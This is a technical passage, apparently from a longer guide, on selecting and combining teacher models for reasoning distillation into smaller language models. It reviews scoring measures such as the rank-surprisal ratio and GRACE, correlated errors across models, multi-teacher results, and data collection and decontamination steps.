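To solve this, Yang and colleagues added a second quantity, the token's rank. The token to which the student assigns the highest probability has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on through the vocabulary.

A token's rank among the student's predictions distinguishes two kinds of unexpected token. For example, a student might give the word "Suppose" a probability of 0.1 at the start of a new step, which ranks it third. The low probability produces a large loss, so the student has something to learn from the word. But the word is already among the student's top choices, so training only has to move it up. A word ranked 400th also produces a large loss, but it is unlike anything the student would normally write. On this account, the best traces contain many tokens that have low probability but still rank near the top.

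For a single token, dividing rank by surprisal captures this, and a low value is good. Averaging that value over a whole trace fails, however. Reasoning text is full of tokens that the student predicts with near certainty. Their surprisal is almost zero, so the division gives an enormous number, and the averages in Yang and colleagues' data ran into the tens of millions. They dealt with this by weighting each token by its surprisal. With rₖ for the rank of token k and sₖ for its surprisal, the weights cancel:

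Σₖ sₖ × (rₖ / sₖ) / Σₖ sₖ = Σₖ rₖ / Σₖ sₖ

The result is simply the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals. One more adjustment is necessary because a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens and a single bizarre one could dominate the sum. Yang and colleagues count any rank above 100 as 100:

rank-surprisal ratio = Σₖ min(rₖ, 100) / Σₖ sₖ

Here are three invented traces of four tokens each, with the student's probability for each token and the token's rank.

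| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar trace | 0.9 (1st) | 0.8 (1st) | 0.95 (1st) | 0.7 (1st) | 4 | 0.74 | 5.4 |
| Useful trace | 0.3 (2nd) | 0.9 (1st) | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.2 (2nd) | 8 | 5.22 | 1.5 |
| Alien trace | 0.001 (60th) | 0.9 (1st) | 0.0001 (400th) | 0.02 (9th) | 170 | 20.14 | 8.4 |

The familiar trace scores badly because there is so little surprise to divide by. The alien trace has plenty of surprise, but its ranks are far worse. (The 400th place counts as 100.)

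Differences between real teachers are much smaller. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the ratio ranged from 2.78 for QwQ-32B to 3.83 for GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek-R1's ratio was 3.00. Its traces were about as surprising as QwQ-32B's but had a higher average rank, 2.48 compared with 2.28.

### How well the ratio predicts

Across the five students, the ratio's correlation with the results of training averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. A crude quality score that rewarded length and words like "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" had a correlation of 0.65, higher than the 0.52 for an AI judge's ratings.

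The figure of 0.86 is probably optimistic. It depends on the cut-off for ranks, and a cut-off of 50 would have given 0.70. Yang and colleagues report the cut-off's effect on the same grid they use to judge the ratio. There are also only 11 teachers, and three of them (the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4) write very short traces, have poor ratios and produce poor students. Without those three, the correlation for the four larger students, recalculated from the published scores, is between 0.65 and 0.81, which is less impressive but still useful.

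The ratio also depends less on the student than it appears to. When Yang and colleagues calculated it with Qwen-3-14B and applied the result to all five students, the correlation fell only to 0.79. Much of what the ratio measures seems to be a general property of the traces, which is consistent with QwQ-32B doing well with every student.

They also tested it as a developer would use it. They took 200 traces from each of six teachers and used it to pick the best two for each student, leaving out reliable teachers like QwQ-32B to make the choice harder. Students trained on the chosen teachers' responses averaged 48.3, compared with 45.7 when the largest teachers were chosen. A perfect choice would have given 48.7.

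Most of that advantage came from the second-ranked teacher. The ratio ranked Qwen-3-30B-Thinking first for all five students, and it was the best available teacher for three of them. Picking the teacher with the highest test score would have given the same first choice. Counting first choices only, the ratio beat picking the largest model by 1.1 points.

The calculation takes little compute because the student processes each trace only once, without any training. A 7-billion-parameter student can process 5,000 traces in under an hour on one GPU. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a closed model.

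Yang and colleagues admit that they have no theory for why the ratio works. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) were looking for the traces that make the student's loss fall fastest, but their results in *LARK* give the intuition some support. Their score uses the formula for the size of the training signal that explained why "Hmm" and "Wait" have so much influence. The student gave the tokens in the selected traces an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 for all the candidates, and its wrong guesses on the selected traces were more concentrated on a few alternatives. This resembles the pattern of low probability and near misses that the rank-surprisal ratio favors.

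### GRACE

The main alternative is GRACE, from *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It scores a teacher using the gradients of its responses. A response's gradient is the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the student's parameters. A teacher scores well if its responses would produce small changes in mostly similar directions.

The calculation uses 512 questions with four responses each. The developer computes the student's gradient for every response, compresses it to 512 numbers and adjusts it for the response's length. The next step is to divide the questions into ten parts and compare each part with the other nine:

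GRACE = average over the ten parts of Σⱼ mⱼ / (λⱼ + c)

Here j runs over the directions in which the parameters could change, mⱼ is the part's average squared gradient along direction j, λⱼ is the share of the other nine parts' gradients that lies along that direction, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. Ignoring c, a squared gradient of 1 adds 1.1 to the score along a direction with a 90% share, and 10 along a direction with a 10% share. Responses that pull the student in unusual directions therefore raise the score, and the researchers link this to a mathematical bound on how much the student memorises individual examples.

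Panigrahi and colleagues compared 15 teachers, each at eight temperature settings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GRACE had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a 1-billion-parameter Llama student and 0.74 with those of an OLMo student of the same size. The teacher's own accuracy had a correlation of only 0.11 with the Llama student's results. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, produced a student that scored 7.7 points below the best one, while the teacher selected using GRACE produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. The advantage was smaller on MATH, a harder set, where the student fell 3.9 points short with the teacher selected using GRACE and 5.9 points short with the most accurate teacher.

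GRACE can also help set a teacher's temperature. For two Qwen teachers, choosing by GRACE gave 0.9 and 0.5, when the best settings were 0.8 and 0.4. One known weakness is that a teacher that keeps repeating itself gets a good score even though its student may learn nothing, because the repetitions become easy to predict and the gradients shrink.

### The measures disagree

Yang and colleagues tested GRACE on their long traces, where it did much worse, with a correlation of 0.59. In their trial with 200 traces, its choices averaged 45.6, no better than picking the largest models.

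Hu and colleagues found the reverse when they used both measures to choose among correct answers from 30 teachers and trained three Qwen2.5 students on the results. Averaged over four maths sets, selecting with GRACE beat selecting with the rank-surprisal ratio by 3.6 points for the smallest student, 12.5 for the middle one and 14.2 for the largest. Their own method did better still. It estimates how much each answer would change the student, then samples from the 20% that would change it least.

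On the maths sets, Hu and colleagues also ordered the answers to each question by the true size of their gradients. GRACE's order closely matched this one, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89, while the rank-surprisal ratio's order was nearly the reverse, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.84.

The students' starting points may explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues used base models, which had to learn how to reason at length and so could learn a lot from surprising text. Hu and colleagues used students that had already been trained as assistants. Further training on maths answers may do such students more harm than good, in which case the text that changes them least would give the best results. This is only a guess, and each comparison comes from researchers promoting their own method. For now, the rank-surprisal ratio has better support for teaching long reasoning to a base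 model, and GRACE has better support for teaching short answers.

Another reason for caution is that the order of the teachers evidently depends on how the developer trains and tests the student. Yu and colleagues used the same design of 5,000 problems and 11 teachers, but when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each teacher separately, both GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were among the best teachers. These were the worst three in Yang and colleagues' grid. The tests differed, since Yu and colleagues used only AMC problems for this comparison and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. Their students were also weaker. Trained on traces chosen by the rank-surprisal ratio, their Qwen-2.5-7B solved 67% of MATH-500 within five attempts, whereas Yang and colleagues' version averaged 87% per attempt. A tighter limit on response length could explain both the lower scores and the different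 order, because it would favour students of teachers that write briefly.

*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes a test that needs even less compute. Each teacher only rephrases a sample of questions, and the developer picks the teacher whose wording gives the student the lowest loss. In the paper's experiments, teachers picked this way trained the student best. But rephrased questions contain no reasoning, so the test can detect little besides unfamiliar wording.

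Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, where answers are easy to check. The students are small, mostly Qwen and Llama models, and Yang and colleagues' newest teachers date from mid-2025. The same teachers, or even the same measure, may not work best for programming or tool use. Each measure also scores teachers separately, so the responses of two teachers with good scores may not work well together.

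### A pilot procedure

Given the disagreements, it makes sense to use the measures to shorten the list of teachers, then do a small training run to choose among those left. No study here has tested this exact procedure.

1. Set aside a few hundred test questions from the tasks the student will actually face, and measure the untrained student on them. Without that baseline, a teacher that makes the student worse can still look like the winner.

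2. Draw 200 questions from the planned training set and have every candidate teacher answer all of them. At the average length in Yang and colleagues' data, this comes to about 1.8 million tokens per teacher.

3. Read a few dozen responses from each teacher and record their average length. Drop any teacher that repeats itself or whose responses often exceed the length the student can handle. If the student has fewer than about 3 billion parameters, keep at least one teacher that writes short solutions.

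4. Run the student over the responses and calculate the rank-surprisal ratio for each teacher, using exactly the text that would go into training. For short answers, calculate GRACE as well. In Yang and colleagues' data, estimates from 200 traces usually differed from those for all 5,000 by less than 0.03, so treat teachers closer together than that as tied.

5. Keep the best two or three teachers, and add the one with the highest test score in case the measures are wrong. Have each of them answer the same 1,000 questions.

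6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on each teacher's answers with identical settings, twice if the budget allows. For a 7-billion-parameter student and long traces, each run should take roughly 11 GPU-hours, a fifth of the cost of Yang and colleagues' full runs.

7. Compare the students on the test questions, using the same length limit and number of attempts that the finished model will have. If two teachers finish within the difference between repeated runs, choose the cheaper one or the one with the clearer licence.

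## How many teachers to use, and how different they should be

A developer who wants only one teacher can choose the best from a pilot run that ranks the teachers separately. A second teacher is worth adding only if the student can learn something from it that it can't learn from the best teacher, most obviously because the second teacher correctly answers some questions that the best teacher gets wrong.

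### What a vote can gain

Suppose three teachers each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, so one teacher's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 points more than any of the teachers. Now suppose that on 60% of the questions all three are right or wrong together. On those questions the vote is no better than one teacher, so the total is

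0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.784 = 0.734

The gain has shrunk from 8.4 points to 3.4. More teachers help in both cases, but the overlap sets a limit.

| Number of teachers, each right 70% of the time | Vote with independent errors | Vote when all agree in being right or wrong on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 78.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 82.0% |

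The limit is 82% because every teacher is wrong on the other 18% of the questions.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best teacher alone. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker teachers sometimes outvote the strong one when it is right.

A teacher that is right 70% of the time might answer each question correctly on 70% of its attempts, or it might always get the same 30% of questions wrong. In the first case, the developer can fix the errors by sampling the same teacher repeatedly and taking the most common answer. In the second, only a different teacher can help. Real models make both kinds of error, so sampling one teacher repeatedly provides some of the benefit of adding a second.

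### When a student can outperform its teachers

In theory, sampling at low temperature from a student trained on pooled answers works like this kind of vote. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using the term "transcendence" for a student that outperforms all of its sources. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass its sources.

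The researchers' explanation is that weak players blunder in many different ways, so their blunders cancel out, while stronger players are more alike. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied than those in the other two. Lowering the temperature also improved play mainly by avoiding large errors in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but more than 5 points in some positions. If the same holds for language models, averaging strong teachers will help less than averaging weak ones.

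Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a student to beat its sources and tested each on invented facts about fictional people and places.

*Averaging out errors* requires sources that cover the same questions and make different mistakes. The researchers simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and believed something false about the rest. A small GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. For any given fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. At ordinary temperature, the model was right about as often as a single expert.

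*Selecting the right source* works even if the other sources share a misconception, as long as the sources write more about what they know. For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a student sampling at its natural probabilities can beat both only if

average over questions of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

where r is a source's expected score on the question and g is its share of the training responses to that question. Say one teacher is right on 90% of law questions and 50% of chemistry questions, and another has the reverse scores. Each averages 70% on an even mixture of the two subjects. If the developer pools their answers equally, the student also averages 70%. If each teacher supplies 80% of the answers in its strong subject, the student averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. In the simulation, students became almost perfect with enough specialised experts, even when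 each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

*Combining knowledge* means answering questions that no source could answer alone. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's currency, the student might work out which currency the person grew up with. This was much harder. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Adding paraphrases of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, it answered more than 60%, because each step then relied on a fact that one of the experts knew. Reasoning traces might similarly help a student combine what it learned from different teachers, although this experiment used simple invented facts rather than real teachers' responses.

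### How often models make the same mistakes

The theory requires teachers that make different errors, but large models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%.

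Choosing teachers from different companies helps less than one might hope. On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising 5.5 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. On the second leaderboard, which covers only open models, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6, while accuracy had a smaller effect. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly known connection.

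Some of this agreement probably has nothing to do with the models' training, though the cause makes little difference to a developer planning a vote. Test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, the best models fail mostly on the hardest questions, and a few of their shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

In two more recent tests, a vote of current models scored lower than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine, where a vote of 12 models scored 88.0% and the best one scored 88.3%. The best possible committee had four members and scored 89.4%, but finding it required knowing the test results in advance.

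Voting is not the only way to use several teachers. A developer who knows the correct answers can keep any response that reaches them, even if only one teacher in 15 was right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the limit for every method that picks one of the models' answers:

best possible accuracy = 1 − β

where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. On the Colombian test at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so β was 1.6%. That sounds very promising, but it partly reflects luck. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, and a lucky guess rarely comes with reasoning worth learning.

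Chen also shows that β can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. If three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and no two models' errors are correlated, the share of questions that all three miss could still be anywhere from 0 to 25%. A developer should therefore count the questions that all the models miss. Among the 67 models Chen studied, combining models rarely beat the best single model unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

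Choosing models for variety helps a little when the candidates are equally capable. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate models, so shared errors are the only reason to choose a weaker model over a stronger one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for their differences gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. The reductions were small, such as 0.9 per 100 questions on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on school maths. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100 on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, came from the varied groups leaving more questions undecided, and those groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers.

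### Similar answers to open questions

Many training examples, such as requests for a story, an advertisement or advice, have no single correct answer. For these, using several teachers is meant to show the student a wider range of good responses.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between two different models' responses to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, it was 0.81. The researchers warned that a group of models might therefore be less diverse than it appears.

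Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the scores for pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. It measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent sameness comes from writing about the same topic in the same format.

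But not all of it does. The original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and people might well choose the river too. Neither study has human responses for comparison. Schaeffer's group tried to collect some but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

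Changing the prompt is an easier way to get variety than adding a teacher. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images nearly tripled one measure of how varied their metaphors were. But the effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The new prompts clearly varied the wording but may not have varied the ideas much.

### Adding teachers one at a time

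All of this evidence comes from comparing the models' own answers. Measuring the effect on a student requires training it with one teacher, then two, then more. Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*. They used the TinyLLM method, which trains the student on the correct answers and on each teacher's explanations. They started with FLAN-T5 XL, then added Llama 2 chat, BioMistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in that order. With each addition, they lowered the weight of every teacher so that the explanations' total weight stayed the same. The table gives the students' average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

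| Student's parameters | Correct answers only, no teacher | 1 teacher | 2 teachers | 3 teachers | 4 teachers | 4 teachers, one chosen per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 43.52 | 40.45 | 42.61 | 40.58 | 41.45 | 45.66 |
| 248 million | 53.12 | 53.59 | 55.33 | 53.13 | 52.76 | 56.56 |
| 783 million | 63.18 | 62.50 | 63.61 | 62.51 | 62.53 | 67.20 |

Every student did best with two teachers, and the middle student did worse with four than with one. Jin and colleagues attribute the decline to "knowledge conflict", in which the student trains on contradictory explanations because the teachers hallucinate, reason differently or have different expertise.

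This explanation is plausible, but they inferred the conflict from the falling scores and did not measure it in the explanations. They also added the teachers in only one order, so we can't tell whether the scores fell because of the number of teachers or because of which ones were added. The third teacher, BioMistral, is a biomedical model that solved only 23% of the riddles in one test. But weak teachers can't fully explain the results, because Llama 2 chat was about as weak on average and adding it helped, while adding Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest of the four, did not bring the scores back.

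The differences are also small. For the smallest student with four teachers, another table in the same paper gives 42.38 instead of 41.45, which would almost erase the decline from two teachers to four. That student did better with no teacher than with any number of teachers under this method.

To fix this, Jin and colleagues gave the student only one explanation per question, which they call knowledge purification. They compared five ways of producing it. Having GPT-4 merge the four explanations into one made almost no difference. Choosing a single teacher for each question worked much better, whether a small router model chose from the question alone or a selector learned from the student's progress. With the router that did best overall (last column of the table), all three students improved every time the researchers added a teacher. The largest went from 62.50 to 64.37, 66.79 and 67.20.

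With two teachers, using both explanations was about as good as choosing between them with the router, and slightly better for the two smaller students. Choosing was better with three or more teachers. In a test with six teachers and an additional dataset, the largest student averaged 58.79 with all the explanations, 60.73 with the best single teacher for each dataset and 65.19 with the router.

Choosing one teacher per question may have helped just by removing bad explanations. The researchers trained the router to prefer teachers that answer correctly, using about 2,000 labelled questions that the students never saw. They did not test choosing a teacher at random for each question, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing well and how much from having one explanation instead of four. The models are also small and old by current standards, and no student outperformed the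 best teacher, which averaged 68.31. Still, the results give a good reason not to add teachers without a way to choose among their responses.

### A mixture that looked worse at first

*TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixture of teachers with a modern student and long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 67,427 examples about telecommunications, then improved it by reinforcement learning with automatic checks of its answers. They compared responses from a mixture of teachers with those from a single teacher, keeping the number of examples the same. The TeleMath benchmark contains calculations, and the TeleLogs benchmark contains questions about the cause of a network fault.

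| Training responses | TeleMath after fine-tuning | TeleLogs after fine-tuning | TeleMath after reinforcement learning | TeleLogs after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single teacher | 72.0 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| Several teachers | 68.0 | 42.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

After fine-tuning, the student trained on one teacher led the student trained on several by 4 points on one test and 17 on the other. A developer who compared them only at this stage would have rejected the mixture of teachers. But after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the student trained on several teachers led by 9.8 and 2.1 points.

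Wang and colleagues credit the diversity of the teachers, but the two datasets also differed greatly in how they were produced. The single teacher worked from one generic prompt, while the mixture used a different procedure for each kind of question. For maths, a program ran the calculations in the reasoning and checked the results. For network faults, the traces had to follow a fixed set of diagnostic rules step by step, so it should hardly matter which model wrote them. A single teacher with the same prompts and checks might have done just as well.

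Wang and colleagues also attribute the reversal more to the procedures than to the teachers. They think the careful traces gave the student a way of reasoning that reinforcement learning could improve, while the generic ones taught it a shallow format. Still, it is odd that the single teacher's student lost almost seven points on TeleMath during training that rewards correct answers. Each dataset had only one run, so the drop could be due to chance. But the experiment shows that a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should compare teachers after that stage, or at least after a short trial of it.

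### Teachers built to differ

A developer can create teachers with different weaknesses instead of searching for them. In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four teachers from the same model, Qwen3-1.7B. The first trained on all the questions. They then removed every question it solved in more than half of its attempts and trained a second teacher from the original model on the rest. They repeated this for the third and fourth, each time removing the questions that any earlier teacher could solve reliably.

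The four purpose-built teachers complemented each other better than four teachers trained on random quarters of the data. With eight attempts per teacher, at least one of the purpose-built teachers solved 59.3% of the problems, averaged over three families of maths competitions, compared with 52.7% for the teachers trained on random quarters. On the AIME competitions, two of the purpose-built teachers did as well as all four of the others.

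Lu and colleagues then combined the four in a student that started from the same original model. They used on-policy distillation, which wouldn't work with a closed model's text alone. The table shows average accuracy per attempt.

| Domain | Average teacher | Best teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 15.91 | 16.37 | 16.70 |
| Programming | 17.85 | 19.23 | 20.83 |
| Following instructions | 25.24 | 26.67 | 28.50 |

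The student beat the best teacher in all three domains, by 2.0%, 8.3% and 6.9% in relative terms. In maths that is only a third of a point, less than it would gain by reliably solving one more of the 40 problems in one of the seven competitions. A larger student, with 4 billion parameters, had a clearer lead in maths, 21.97 to 20.55.

How the researchers combined the teachers mattered more than having four of them. When all four had equal weight, the maths score was 15.81, close to the teachers' average and below the best teacher's score, much as the averaging theory would predict. Ignoring teachers that did badly on a question and giving more weight to those that did well raised the score only to 15.99.

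Most of the improvement came from an extra term for questions on which one teacher was clearly better than the other reliable ones. It picks out the tokens that this teacher favours and the others don't. For each of the teacher's eight most likely tokens, the weight is proportional to

p × max(0, log(p / q) − γ)

where p is the best teacher's probability for the token, q is the weighted average of the other teachers' probabilities, and γ is a margin that screens out small differences. Suppose the best teacher gives "Suppose" a probability of 0.6 and "Let" 0.3, while the others average 0.2 and 0.3. Without the margin, "Suppose" has a weight of 0.66 and "Let" has none, so the term pushes the student only towards the word that sets the best teacher apart. Ordinary averaging would have diluted exactly that preference. With this term, four teachers produced a maths score of 16.70 and two produced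 16.10.

This study found a benefit from using more than two teachers, while the TinyLLM experiment found a loss. The teachers in Lu and colleagues' study shared a starting point, were designed to complement each other, and influenced the student only on questions they could answer. But the study did not report results for a student distilled from the best teacher alone, or for a single teacher given as much reinforcement learning as all four together. Either might have come closer to the performance of the student trained with four teachers.

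### Deciding whether to add another

No particular number of teachers is best across these studies. What a new teacher adds depends on which questions it gets right and on what the developer does with the wrong answers.

Suppose the current teacher solves 80 of 100 test questions. Candidate B solves 78, including 4 that the current teacher missed. Candidate C solves 70, including 9 that the current teacher missed. If the developer can check answers and keep only the correct responses, C is the better addition, because it raises the number of questions covered to 89, while B raises it to 84. If the developer can't check answers and mixes the teachers' responses equally, C lowers the average accuracy of the training data to 75%, while B lowers it to 79%. B is then the safer choice, though using the current teacher alone may be even safer.

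Before counting C's 9 questions as a gain, the developer should run the current teacher on them several more times, since it may have failed some of them by chance. A real comparison also needs several hundred questions, because a difference between 4 and 9 could easily be chance. If C still solves a useful number of problems that the current teacher can't, the developer should then train two small students on the same number of responses, one with C's responses included and one without.

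## Collecting and checking the responses

After choosing teachers, a developer needs questions to ask them and a way to turn their responses into training examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for *Open Thoughts*, the most thorough public study of this work. In a typical experiment, they changed one step, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, programming and science. They kept the best option for each step before moving on to the next.

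The project used one teacher at a time, usually DeepSeek-R1. Its findings about questions should mostly apply to several teachers too, because they depend little on which model writes the answers. Its findings about sampling and checking are less certain to apply, because answers from several teachers contradict each other more often than answers from one.

### Gathering the questions

Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science, including forums, competitions, textbooks and questions written by language models. R1 answered the questions from every source. The student averaged 38.8 when trained on the best source of programming questions and 21.6 when trained on the worst. Replacing R1 with the best teacher they tried added only 1.9 points, so the choice of questions can matter far more than the choice of teacher. Questions written by models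 worked about as well as questions written by people.

They then divided the 31,600 examples equally among the top one, two, four, eight or 16 sources.

| Programming sources | Average on all eight tests | Average on programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 |

One or two sources also worked best for maths and science. The larger mixtures contained poorer questions, so this doesn't show that variety is harmful. The researchers had also ranked the sources on the same tests, which favours sources that resemble those tests.

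Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, drew on a much broader pool of 2.8 million questions, on subjects from engineering to law. Their students beat students trained on OpenThoughts data on three broad tests of academic knowledge. A developer should therefore rank sources on the tasks the student will face. If the teachers have different specialities, the list also needs enough questions in each one's strong subject, or the weaker teachers will add little.

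### Removing test questions

If a test question gets into the training data, the student's score on it means little. Guha and colleagues used two checks to prevent this. The first compares the characters of a training question and a test question:

similarity = 100 × (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer text)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. They discarded any question with a similarity of 75 or more, and any that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question.

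Each check can catch copies that the other misses. If someone pastes a 300-character test question into a 500-character prompt, the similarity is only 60, but the two texts share long runs of tokens. Changing every tenth word may leave no shared run of 13 tokens, but the similarity stays high.

The researchers tested the method by planting 3,092 test questions, some lightly edited, among 3,000 clean ones. It missed 12 of the planted questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of the clean ones. A full paraphrase or a translation would be harder to catch.

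With several teachers, the developer can run these checks once on the shared list, before paying for any answers. The checks can't detect whether a teacher was trained on the test questions, and each extra teacher raises the chance that one was. Test questions written after the newest teacher's release are the safest.

### Keeping the harder questions

Answering every available question would cost too much, so Guha and colleagues looked for the most useful ones. For programming, the best method was rating each question's difficulty from 1 to 10 with GPT-4o-mini and keeping the hardest. For maths and science, it was answering each question with a small model and keeping those with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, the best method improved the average by 4% for maths and 6% for programming.

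GPT-4o-mini's ratings seem to reflect how hard the maths questions were for R1, which was right more than 75% of the time on questions rated 1 and less than 57% of the time on those rated 10.

Li and colleagues instead treated a question as hard when R1 and an ordinary Llama model gave different answers. A developer with several teachers can get this signal from a short trial run with little extra work. A second teacher may help on questions where the teachers disagree, but at least one teacher is probably wrong on each of them, so they also need the most careful checking.

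### Temperature, length and repeated samples

Guha and colleagues used the same sampling settings for every teacher. This simplifies comparison, but it isn't necessarily the best way to collect data. Panigrahi and colleagues found that the best temperature can differ between teachers. A temperature of zero would be a poor choice for repeated sampling because the teacher would write nearly the same response every time.

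Strict length limits lowered scores a lot. A student trained on 12,000 full traces, which averaged about 11,600 tokens, had an average score of 51.4. The score fell to 42.3 when the researchers dropped every trace longer than 8,192 tokens, and to 34.2 with a limit of 2,048. Part of the loss must come from having fewer examples, since the researchers did not replace the dropped traces.

A length limit is also more likely to remove incorrect responses and responses to hard questions. When one distilled 7-billion-parameter model was tested on AIME 2024, its correct responses averaged about 7,800 tokens and its incorrect ones about 18,200. With several teachers, a shared limit changes each teacher's share of the data. A limit of 8,192 tokens would remove far more responses from Qwen-3-8B than from GPT-OSS-120B, whose responses are shorter. It is better to set a generous limit, drop responses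 that break off before the answer, and count how many are dropped from each teacher. Li and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens and kept only complete responses.

Guha and colleagues also compared asking each question once, four times and 16 times. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, 16 answers per question require only 1,975 questions. For science, after they removed exact duplicate questions, the student averaged 35.0 with one answer per question, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with 16. For maths, four answers did best and 16 came second. The researchers chose 16 everywhere because it lets a limited supply of good questions produce a dataset 16 times as large, with little or no loss of quality.

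They did not compare 16 answers from one teacher with four answers from each of four teachers. Repeated sampling from one teacher works so well that it would be hard to beat by using four.

### One format for every teacher

Different teachers mark the start of their reasoning, their code and their final answers in different ways, which can cause problems. In OpenThoughts, for example, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 76.0 on AIME 2024, matching R1, but only 0.8 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. It often left out the tags that the grading software uses to find code in a response. A student trained on its programming responses averaged 0.5 on the programming tests, compared with 27.2 for a student trained on R1's.

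The student had probably learned to leave out the tags, and a short script might have fixed most of the problem. Format doesn't explain everything, though, because Phi-4 also produced the worst student when the questions were about maths.

The grading software can also produce misleading scores. One student scored 55.0 on MATH500 when one program extracted its answers and 82.2 when another did. A developer who compares teachers with a single grader may be measuring which teacher's format the grader can parse.

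A safe approach is to split each response into its reasoning and final answer, then format them all with the same template. The template should put every final answer in the same place and notation, and all code in the same tags. The developer should also store the original response with the teacher's name, version and settings, so it can trace a fault to one teacher and remove it.

The script should leave the reasoning unchanged, because Ding and colleagues showed that students can learn much less from rewritten traces. When Guha and colleagues removed passages of self-correction, such as those beginning with "wait", the average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 328, and the student's average score fell by about half.

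### Should the developer remove wrong answers?

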